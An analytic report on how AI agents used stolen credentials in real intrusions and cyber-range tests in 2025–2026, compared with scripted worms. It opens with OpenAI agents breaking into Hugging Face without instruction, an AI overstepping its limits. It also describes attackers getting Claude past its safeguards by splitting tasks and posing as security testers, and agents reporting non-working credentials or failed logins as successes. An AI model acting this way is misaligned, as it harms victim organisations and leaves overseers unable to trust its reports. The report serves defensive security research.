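The number of attackers grew as more agents found the message board and joined those already there, but OpenAI had started all of them. Unlike a machine infected by a worm, a captured worker at Hugging Face did not become another attacker, though it gave the existing agents more access and more credentials. To spread as a worm, the agents would have had to start a working copy of themselves on a captured machine, as the Toronto worm did, and that copy would have needed access to a language model.

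## Attackers' AI agents and stolen credentials, 2025–2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Security researchers reported four other cases between November 2025 and November 2026 in which spies and criminals deliberately used AI agents against other organizations. All four involved stolen credentials.

### Espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic discovered the first campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were using its product. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

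The attackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually and passed them to several copies of Claude. The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms that were testing defenses. Their program tracked progress and moved each attack from one phase to the next, so ordinary software did some of the work, as it did in the Toronto worm.

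People chose the targets. In the break-in that Anthropic describes step by step, Claude found a flaw in the target's systems, wrote an exploit and tested it. After a person reviewed the result and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in. Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

Once inside a network, Claude collected credentials from internal services and configuration files. It tried them on databases, software repositories and logging systems, and worked out which services each credential opened and what access it gave. In one example, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the users' password hashes and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It also created a new account so the attackers could return. That took two to six hours, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what data to take.

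The report is inconsistent about who decided to use the stolen credentials. In one passage, people authorized their use for lateral movement, while another limits human approval to particularly sensitive systems. Both could be true if a person approved using the credentials in general and then reviewed only the logins to sensitive systems. Claude would then have chosen most of the individual logins.

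Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work but does not explain how it counted. In its two timed examples, the human part took about 3 to 5 percent of the time. A person could still have stopped either attack by withholding approval, so the AI's share of the work is a poor measure of who was in control.

Claude also sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle for credentials than for other findings, because an attacker can test a password immediately by trying to log in. However, testing false credentials produces more failed logins for defenders to notice.

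### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The second campaign appears in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which the company's threat intelligence group published on September 8. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced it to an attacker apparently after money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

The attacker broke into one organization's cloud infrastructure, then set up a group of agents there. The opening of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the first break-in to agents too, but the rest of the article matches SiliconANGLE's order of events. Neither article explains how the attacker got in.

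A person supplied a short prompt and a set of written instructions for an AI coding chatbot. AI agents then scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and fixed errors as they arose. The operation, including planning and building the software, took less than six hours and yielded thousands of third-party credentials. Because the agents worked from a hijacked cloud environment, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organization.

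John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, called the incident "a mass exploitation campaign," as quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). That suggests the agents used software flaws to get the credentials. Neither ITPro nor SiliconANGLE reports that anyone later logged in with the stolen credentials, so the case is good evidence that agents can collect credentials quickly, but not that they can spread by using them.

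According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the campaign, which stood out for its speed and independence. Scripted malware such as Shai-Hulud also collects credentials in bulk, but in this campaign a few written instructions replaced a finished program, and the agents could repair the operation while it ran.

CyberInsider also describes the separate discovery of an exposed server that attackers used to run an AI system called "Recon". Its dashboard could sort more than 23,800 stolen secrets and check which were valid.

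### From a public secret to a company's data in five minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) described attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing an organization's defenses by attacking them. A person gives ARTEX an objective in plain language, and agents built on a language model plan the steps, run the tools and decide what to do with each result. This description of ARTEX comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by an employee of GitGuardian, which sells software for managing leaked credentials.

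The attackers used ARTEX to search public code on GitHub for application secrets. An application secret is like a password that a program can use to log in to a company's cloud services with its own permissions. The secrets were public, so the attackers did not need an exploit to obtain them.

In one intrusion, an agent found such a secret and signed in as the application. Five minutes after the search began, it was copying data from the company's key vault, a service for storing passwords and keys. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. Help Net Security states that no person helped with the correction, and five minutes would have left little time for anyone to approve each step. People probably only chose the tool and set the objective.

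The same attackers, or others sharing their infrastructure, entered more than one organization. From October 28, Microsoft saw a single internet address use valid application credentials to sign in to "downstream tenants" (Jones, 2026, *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*). A tenant is one organization's part of Microsoft's cloud. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from key vaults and storage accounts and misused the victim's AI services. Besides using published secrets, they also tried to exploit software flaws and steal login tokens.

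Stolen application credentials can let an attacker move between companies, as stolen publishing tokens did for Shai-Hulud. If a supplier's application has access to its customers' tenants, one stolen secret may give an attacker access to all of them. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to an attack through ConnectWise, whose software IT providers use to manage their clients' systems. That attack also led to abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments.

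### Standard tools in the campaigns Unit 42 tracked

Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe several campaigns they tracked for Unit 42 in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate break-ins on more than one type of system. Its topics include credential harvesting, lateral movement and gaining higher privileges.

The agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces of how they operated. Anthropic likewise found that the 2025 espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. If human intruders use the same tools, an agent contributes mostly by choosing which to run and interpreting the output.

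### What an agent can do with a found credential

An intruder who comes across a credential has to recognize it, work out which system it opens, and find another way if the first attempt fails. Scripted worms can do each of these to a limited extent.

Scripts recognize credentials mainly by where they are stored or what they look like. That works for an access token with a fixed format, but not for a password in the middle of a sentence. Suppose one file has a note that the stock database has moved to a new server and kept its old login, and a second file, from two years earlier, contains that login. A script that searches for known formats may miss both, but an agent that reads both files can work out that the old login should work on the new server.

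According to Help Net Security, GitGuardian tested part of this ability by hiding nine credentials in a simulated GitHub project, in settings files, older versions of the code and side branches. It then gave the project to a version of ARTEX without a secrets scanner, sometimes asking only for a general security assessment. GitGuardian concluded that the agents' general abilities, such as running commands and fetching web content, were enough to find credentials without a scanner. Only four of the roughly 45 attack frameworks it cataloged came with a scanner connected to the agent. But GitGuardian planted the credentials itself, and a real company's files contain far more misleading text.

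Such agents could find many exposed credentials. Microsoft reports more than 40,000 in the identity directories of 2,500 tenants, an average of 16 per tenant. It warns that attackers increasingly search these directories for credentials they can use for lateral movement.

Malware with fixed code can also use a language model to find secrets, so its author doesn't have to write rules for every kind of secret. The malware in the Nx attack, known as "s1ngularity", did this. According to Microsoft, the attack leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

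An application secret is of little use until the intruder knows which application and organization it belongs to, and that information may be elsewhere in the same project. Language models can evidently find at least some of it, since Microsoft sells defenders an AI tool that searches ordinary text for credentials and for the "doors" they open.

Attackers do not always need such inference, because they can try every credential on every system, as Olympic Destroyer did with its list of accounts. Anthropic says that Claude "systematically" tested stolen credentials across internal systems in the espionage campaign, which sounds closer to Olympic Destroyer's method than to deduction. Claude may have reasoned about where each credential was likely to work, but the published description does not establish this.

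The 28-second correction in Microsoft's case is the clearest example of recovery from failure. A script could have tried several versions of the interface in turn, but only if its programmer had expected that particular problem, and it would have needed only a fraction of a second. The delay is about as long as one would expect a language model to take to read the error messages and prepare new requests. A skilled person might just have managed it in that time too, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the agent acted without help.

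Reading an error message and changing a request is still a small adjustment. NotPetya could also switch from stolen credentials to an exploit when the credentials failed, but it could use only the methods its author had included. Google makes the same distinction in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, contrasting traditional scripts with systems "capable of reasoning through complex tasks". Google's own six-hour case only partly supports this, because the agents fixed problems as they worked but followed instructions that a person had written in advance.

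### Doubts about autonomy

Some of the doubts come from the companies that reported the campaigns. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft observed in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* that attacks using AI typically still had a human in the loop. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* summarizes another Microsoft report, which found that people still made the key decisions and that attackers were not yet using agents widely.

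In September, Google added a caveat to its report, but accounts of it differ. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports only that Google had not seen agents both discover unknown flaws and exploit them without human involvement. An attacker with a valid password does not need an unknown flaw, so CyberInsider's version would not rule out a fully autonomous attack that used only stolen credentials.

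Google's tone had changed by November 16. It titled the next edition of its tracker "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The ARTEX intrusions had come to light in the meantime. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) called intrusions of this kind "highly-automated", a weaker claim than "autonomous".

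Microsoft also changed its position, though by less. On November 25, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. They used it to speed up existing work such as reconnaissance and credential attacks. Agents were therefore no longer rare among advanced attackers, but these groups were adding them to operations that people already ran.

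Anthropic's main argument that the AI acted autonomously in the espionage campaign is the speed of the attack, which peaked at several requests per second. No person could work that fast, but an ordinary script could, so the speed shows that the attack was automated, though not necessarily that the AI was reasoning. Anthropic's records of how the attackers used Claude are better evidence. However, its report names no victims and includes no logs or technical traces, so outsiders cannot check its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

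### The limits of incident reports

Each company could see only part of what happened, and each had something to sell.

| Reporter | What it could observe | Related products |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attackers' use of Claude | AI models, which it recommends for defense |
| Google | Mandiant's investigations, groups it tracks and activity on its platforms | Google AI Threat Defense |
| Microsoft | Logins and other activity in its own services | Microsoft Perception and other security software |
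| Unit 42 | Systems of Palo Alto Networks' customers and incidents it investigates | Security software and incident response |

Anthropic acknowledges that it has no view of other companies' models. It also could not see what the attackers did outside Claude, so it may have underestimated how much of the work people did. Microsoft could follow an agent's actions in its own cloud, and perhaps on GitHub, which it owns, but would not normally see the attackers' instructions or any conversation they had with the agent.

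Attackers can also hide their agents from AI companies. Google suspects that one group, UNC6508, ran openly available models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the prompts. Reports based on the use of commercial models will miss such groups.

The detected campaigns may have been unusually easy to spot. Anthropic caught the espionage group because the group's activity was so sustained, the attackers Microsoft described used one internet address for many logins, and the agents Unit 42 described left distinctive traces. An agent that made fewer attempts and left ordinary traces might look like a human intruder or escape notice, so the published cases could understate how many attackers use agents.

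Companies also have reasons to publish the most dramatic cases. Some other intrusions that used AI reportedly took longer than Microsoft's five minutes. An FBI alert, cited by Help Net Security, reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate credential theft and went from a developer's machine to full control of a cloud environment in less than 72 hours. These times measure different things, since copying some data is easier than gaining full control, so five minutes may not be typical of a whole attack.

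In a larger collection of cases, Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity to categories in a standard catalog of attack techniques. But the catalog has no categories for the behavior that distinguishes the most dangerous users of AI. Its categories can show that an attacker stole a credential, but not whether a person or an agent decided to use it, so these cases do not settle the question either.

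Commercial interest is a reason to treat the reports' broadest claims with caution, though it does not make the reports false. Google announced a new era in a post promoting its defense product. Less than four weeks after Microsoft's report on leaked secrets, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presented a Microsoft product as the defense against the same tool.

The ARTEX campaign has the best outside support. A day before Microsoft's report, the security company Todyl published findings on intrusions from the same internet address, in which the attackers also signed in with stolen secrets. Todyl's findings make it very likely that the break-ins happened much as Microsoft described. They are weaker evidence that the agent worked alone, because login records look the same whether a person or a program sent the request.

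### Whether any campaign copied itself

None of this evidence shows a campaign spreading by copying itself. In the espionage case, people entered each target into a central program, and Claude ran on Anthropic's service. The group apparently relied on people to expand the operation, passing its access to other teams after the initial intrusions. The single internet address in the ARTEX case also suggests the attackers worked from one place, since a worm's copies would have attacked from the machines they infected.

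Google's six-hour campaign came closest to self-spreading, because the agents operated from a victim's cloud. But the attacker had put them there, and neither ITPro nor SiliconANGLE describes the agents installing copies of themselves at the organizations whose credentials they took.

Attackers have, however, found places to run a model, which a worm like the Toronto one would need. Google suspects one group of running models in hijacked clouds, and SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense.

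## Whether reasoning agents would rely on credentials more than scripted worms

The AI agents behind the attacks of 2025 and 2026 used stolen credentials a great deal, but so had scripted worms years earlier. The table sets eight cases side by side. (The fourth row describes simulated intruders on maps of real logins, not an actual attack.)

| Case | First foothold | Main means of spread | What limited it | Speed | Did the attacker reason? |
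|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | A supplier's software update | Stolen credentials, with two exploits | The machines it could enter by either route; a restart timer | About 10,000 machines at Merck in 90 seconds | No |
| Rebuilt NotPetya, first live test | A machine the testers chose | Stolen credentials, after exploits on three machines | The size of the network | All 107 machines within 45 minutes | No |
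| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Administrator accounts the attackers already held | Stolen credentials only | The accounts it had collected; its own shutdown of each machine | Unknown | No, though people chose where to start it |
| Login data from real networks | One machine, by assumption | Stolen credentials, by assumption | The login graph | Over 700 machines in a day for the median intruder in one simulation | No |
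| Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026 | An infected package | Stolen publishing tokens | Removal of infected packages | 444 packages in about four hours | No |
| Toronto worm, 2026 | A machine the researchers supplied | Many different weaknesses, some of them passwords | Failed attacks and limited computing power | Five days to take half of 33 machines | Yes, within fixed steps |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Two software flaws | Stolen and forged credentials | Revoked credentials, repaired flaws and rebuilt machines | Under 13 hours from first command to administrator-level access | Yes |
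| Attackers' AI agents, 2025–2026 | A flaw in one campaign, a published secret in another | Stolen credentials | Human approval in one campaign; unreported in the others | Five minutes to one company's data in the fastest case | Yes, with people setting the goals |

Credentials were the main means of spread in every case except the Toronto experiment, where about a third of the takeovers began with a credential. They less often provided access to the first machine.

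The scripted worms were generally much faster because a script doesn't have to wait for a language model's output before each step. The five minutes in the ARTEX intrusion was the time an agent took to reach one company's data, so it isn't comparable to the time a worm takes to spread through a network.

These cases show no link between reasoning and heavier use of credentials. Olympic Destroyer did not reason and spread using only credentials, and the rebuilt NotPetya apparently used them to enter 96 percent of the machines in its first live test. At Hugging Face, four of the seven steps used credentials. A scripted worm's reliance on credentials depends on how it was written, and WannaCry, Witty and Code Red did not use them at all. An agent could therefore rely on credentials far more than WannaCry but less than Olympic Destroyer.

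### Two meanings of "rely more"

Agents might use stolen credentials in a larger proportion of their attacks than scripted worms do, or credentials might account for a larger share of the machines they enter. One can be true while the other is false, as in this invented example.

| | Scripted worm | Reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked | 10 | 10 |
| Companies where it used a stolen credential | 2 | 8 |
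| Machines entered with credentials | 100 | 200 |
| Machines entered with exploits | 100 | 600 |
| Credentials' share of machines entered | 50% | 25% |

The agent uses credentials in four times as many attacks as the scripted worm, but they account for half as large a share of its spread because its advantage with exploits is even greater. A company assessing whether exposed logins put it at risk would want to know the number of attacks. The share matters more for predicting how far an outbreak would spread if every stolen login stopped working.

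### The case for heavier reliance

An agent can recognize secrets that a script would miss. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes an early agent tested on a Windows network. It searched shared files for credentials, including a message between two employees in which an odd word might have been a password. It also generated likely passwords from the year the organization had supposedly set up the network. Professional testers thought these suggestions valuable. But the researchers had told the agent the year and directed it toward guessing passwords, so this is evidence of what it could do with credentials, not that it preferred to use them.

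*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a better example, in which an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 faced a defending agent in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The defending agent changed every password in the domain, but the network's monitoring system recorded the commands it used, including the new passwords. The attacking agent got into the monitoring system with a default login that the defender had overlooked, read the records, and found a domain administrator's new password. Someone writing a scripted worm would be very unlikely to plan for that sequence of events.

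Valid logins also resemble normal work. In the same contest, the defending agent noticed more than 6,000 failed password guesses and blocked their source address, but it did not stop the attacker from logging in to the monitoring system with a valid account. Test networks are a poor place to judge this advantage because they have few or no real employees, which leaves little normal work for an intruder to hide in. An agent also has no reason to avoid detection there unless someone is defending the network.

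Finally, one credential can give access to many machines. In another of these networks, which represented a hospital group and a government agency, the attacking agent worked out a shared administrator password that let it into six machines it had been unable to enter. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the shared password the most damaging weakness in the scenario.

The last two advantages make credentials attractive to any intruder, including a scripted worm, so they don't explain why agents would rely on them more. Agents differ from scripted worms only in being able to interpret what they find and work out which login is worth having. Powell's comparison of an informed intruder with a random one suggests that choosing logins this way could spare an agent many of them, provided it can discover where the powerful sessions are.

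### The case against

The main argument against agents relying more on credentials is that exploits are becoming cheap. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
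| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without help. It is the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or to carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal.

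Stolen credentials helped NotPetya spread on newly patched networks, but they would give a worm much less of an advantage if it could exploit an unknown flaw. No patch exists for such a flaw, so every reachable machine that runs the software is unpatched, even at a company that has patched 97 percent of its machines against last month's flaw. The worm might need stolen credentials only for machines that don't run that software.

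An intruder's use of credentials also depends on what it has already found, as Guan and colleagues saw in Toronto. In one run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent found nothing and took over no machines on the hospital and government network in more than four and a half hours, even though the defending agent used a weaker model and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. The paper attributes this to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which the network had from the start. Those measures can't be the whole explanation, because the same attacking agent had taken three machines there in an undefended session of about four hours, and eventually took 16 over several days.

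Defenders can also change a stolen password, but they can't patch a flaw until someone has found it and written a fix. The company network gives some idea of how much this helps.

| Run on the company network | Time | Machines taken over, out of 13 discovered |
|---|---|---|
| No defender, first session | 5 hours 4 minutes | 6 |
| No defender, second session | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
| Defender that changed the domain's passwords | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |
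| Defender that did not change them | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the longer time and the drop from 11 machines to six mainly to the new passwords. The longer time is stronger evidence than the drop, because the first undefended session also ended with six machines, after some workstations crashed. They ran each defended setup only once, and the defender that changed the passwords also added firewall rules. The attacker still gained control of the domain despite the new passwords, because it could read them in the logs.

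Defenders can detect unusual logins too. When the better defending agent protected the hospital and government network, the attacker's activity set off 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes. The defender shut it out 16 minutes later, before it had taken over any machines. The attacker was still scanning and guessing at that point, so the run shows how conspicuous an agent can be while looking for a credential, but is weak evidence about one that already has a valid login. Even with valid logins, an agent that entered dozens of machines in an hour would leave many unusual logins for software such as Hopper to find.

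### Choosing the cheapest route on each machine

Agents may have no general preference and use whichever method is least burdensome on each machine. Suppose trying a stolen login has burden L and works with probability p, while preparing an exploit has burden E and works with probability q. The burden can include the agent's time, the price of running the model and the risk of detection. If one method fails, the agent tries the other, and one method's failure doesn't affect the other's chances.

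If the agent starts with the login, its average cost is L + (1 − p)E. If it starts with the exploit, the average is E + (1 − q)L. Starting with the login is cheaper when

L/p < E/q

Suppose a login attempt takes one minute and works on one machine in 20, so L/p is 20 minutes. An exploit takes two hours to prepare and works half the time, so E/q is 240 minutes. The agent should try the login first. If a better model can prepare the exploit in five minutes, E/q falls to 10 minutes, and the agent should start with the exploit.

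Whether the agent tries the login or the exploit first has little effect on the share of entries made with credentials. With the login first, the agent enters 5 percent of machines that way and another 47.5 percent with exploits, so credentials account for about one entry in ten. With the exploit first, they account for about one in 20. The agent could therefore try a stolen password on every machine in the company and still spread mostly through exploits. But if it finds a technician's account that works everywhere, starting with the login makes credentials account for nearly all of its spread.

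In this model, the share depends much more on the login graph than on how the agent reasons. Reasoning can raise p if the agent works out which account belongs on which machine. But cheaper and better AI models mostly reduce E, because a login attempt already costs almost nothing, while much of the cost of an exploit is the AI model's own work. An exploit also costs less per machine when the agent can reuse it on more identical machines.

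Agents that can switch methods don't necessarily follow such a rule. In one of the networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, the agent needed administrator rights on ten web servers it had just entered. It apparently tried to exploit two software flaws first, which failed because the servers were patched, and then guessed a default password, which worked. Trying the password first would have been quicker.

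### Incalmo and the networks built to test it

Incalmo is a system that lets a language model plan an attack on a network while specialized programs carry out each step. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. It captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of them, while the best earlier system did so in three. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

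Some of the networks imitate real break-ins, such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The intruders entered two web servers through a published flaw for which a patch existed. On one server they found unencrypted credentials and used them to enter database servers and copy data from 48 databases. An agent in a network modeled on Equifax has to do much the same, exploiting a flaw to get in and then using credentials to go further. Incalmo's results therefore show that an agent can combine the two methods, but Singer and colleagues had largely decided in advance where it would need each one.

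Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used two networks from the same collection and described the routes in enough detail to count them. The company network described above is a third.

| Network | Machines | Entered through a flaw | Entered with credentials | Not taken over | Credentials' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network modeled on Equifax | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Larger company network | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
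| Company network with monitoring system | 13 discovered | 0 | 11 | 2 | 100% |

In runs without a defender, the same agent, running the same model, used credentials for between half and all of its spread, depending on the network. In the third network, it used only default or reused logins and administration tools, and no software flaws, because the network's designers had included many of them. In the second, it failed to find the only connection to the databases, so stolen keys could not help it reach them.

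These counts cover only how the agent entered each machine. Gaining full control often took a second step, and in the 30-machine network the agent used a default password for that step on all 20 machines it took over. Credentials therefore played some part in every takeover, and the flaw played a part in ten. The researchers' company makes one of the models they tested as a defender, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor one route of attack over another.

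### ARTEMIS on a working university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI systems on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and no planned route for an attacker to follow. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising agent that starts other agents to investigate promising leads. Its better version found nine genuine weaknesses in ten hours and came second overall. Incalmo, which had done very well on simulated networks, got stuck while surveying the network and found nothing.

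The professionals got in through software flaws and default or weak passwords, then used the credentials they found to gain more access. The best of them were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a first success. ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and move on, and it missed a more serious weakness on one machine by doing so. It also reported some failed logins as successful, because the sites responded normally when it tried default passwords but only sent it back to the login page.

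On this evidence, a reasoning agent relied on credentials less than skilled people did. But the task was to find and report weaknesses, not to spread, and everyone started with an ordinary student account. The models also date from 2025, and neither fault looks lasting. A year later, the agents at Hugging Face spent days building on their first success.

### The UK institute's company networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version finished in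 six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps a model must complete include exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving laterally. Since finishing requires all three, a model's success doesn't show which it would choose.

The institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, comes closer to offering a choice, because its designers did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which took place between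 November 10 and 13.

The network, which SpecterOps helped build, belongs to a fictional research company. It has three separate groups of Windows domains, for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started without any login for the domains. Their task was to obtain the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account, a credential that would give access to every Windows machine in that domain.

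| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

To get there, the models did original security research. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks. This sounds much more like looking for weaknesses than trying out found passwords, and it suggests that agents can find another way in when a company leaves few credentials exposed. The institute's description, as Zorz reports it, doesn't separate the steps that used flaws from those that used credentials, so the share that relied on credentials can't be compared with the other tests.

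Some features of the test made credentials less useful than in a real company, and others made them more useful. The network had no real users, so the models presumably had few open sessions to steal. But the institute had turned off Credential Guard, which protects some credentials in memory, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A router error let the models contact the domain controllers and other internal services without first taking over the machines in between, which removed much of the need for lateral movement. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test breaking in separately from moving around inside, which should make the routes easier to compare.

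No security team was monitoring Zero Energy or The Last Ones, so nobody would have investigated an odd login or a crashed service, although Zero Energy did have automatic protection running. If the main reason agents would choose credentials is to avoid being noticed, neither test would show it.

### Stolen credentials in the 2026 intrusion statistics

Two large annual reports track how attackers get into real organizations. One is from the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects data on breaches from many sources. Its 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025. Exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Exploits started 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

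Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers intrusions that its Mandiant unit investigated, ranks exploits as the most common way in for the sixth year in a row, at 32 percent of intrusions in 2025. Stolen credentials came fourth at 9 percent, behind phishing (11 percent) and access left over from an earlier compromise (10 percent), according to SecurityWeek. Some of that earlier access may also have involved stolen logins, so 9 percent could be too low.

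These figures describe the first step into an organization, before any lateral movement. NotPetya would count as neither an exploit nor a stolen credential because it arrived in a software update, regardless of how it spread afterward. Verizon also counts credential abuse at any stage of a breach. According to Passwork, which sells password-management software, Verizon's figures for credential abuse are 13 percent of breaches as the first step and 39 percent at any stage.

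If the 13 percent are part of the 39, two-thirds of the breaches that involved stolen credentials had begun some other way. In the rebuilt NotPetya's first live test and at Hugging Face, stolen credentials also came into use only after the initial entry. Not all of this later use was lateral movement, since an intruder may also use a stolen login to open a single mailbox or cloud service. The figures also count breaches rather than machines, so a breach counts once whether the intruder entered one machine with a stolen login or a thousand.

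The statistics also provide little evidence about AI. Google does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and most of the successful intrusions it saw came from human and systemic failures. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploits more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though new models will probably make the problem worse. The statistics are best treated as a baseline for mostly human attackers, from just before agents became common.

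### Which kind of reliance is likely to grow

Agents will probably use stolen credentials in a larger share of attacks than scripted worms have. Many worms had no code for using credentials, but a capable agent can recognize a password in a file and try it without being programmed to do so. In all three networks where the routes can be counted, the agent used credentials, including the two where it began by exploiting a flaw. As an agent gets better at exploiting flaws, it will also get onto more machines where it can find credentials.

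There is much less reason to expect credentials to account for a larger share of the machines agents enter. The scripted worms that used stolen logins already spread mostly or entirely through them, so an agent's share could hardly be higher. The share would fall if agents had better exploits and rise if they guessed better where a login works. Zero Energy suggests that exploits have improved very quickly in 2026, and no test has yet measured a similar gain in the use of credentials.

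Reliance on stolen credentials will probably vary more between companies than between agents. If a help-desk account can log in to every laptop, an agent and a script will both use it. If a company has removed such accounts, a credential-stealing script can do little, but an agent can still spend $168 looking for a flaw.
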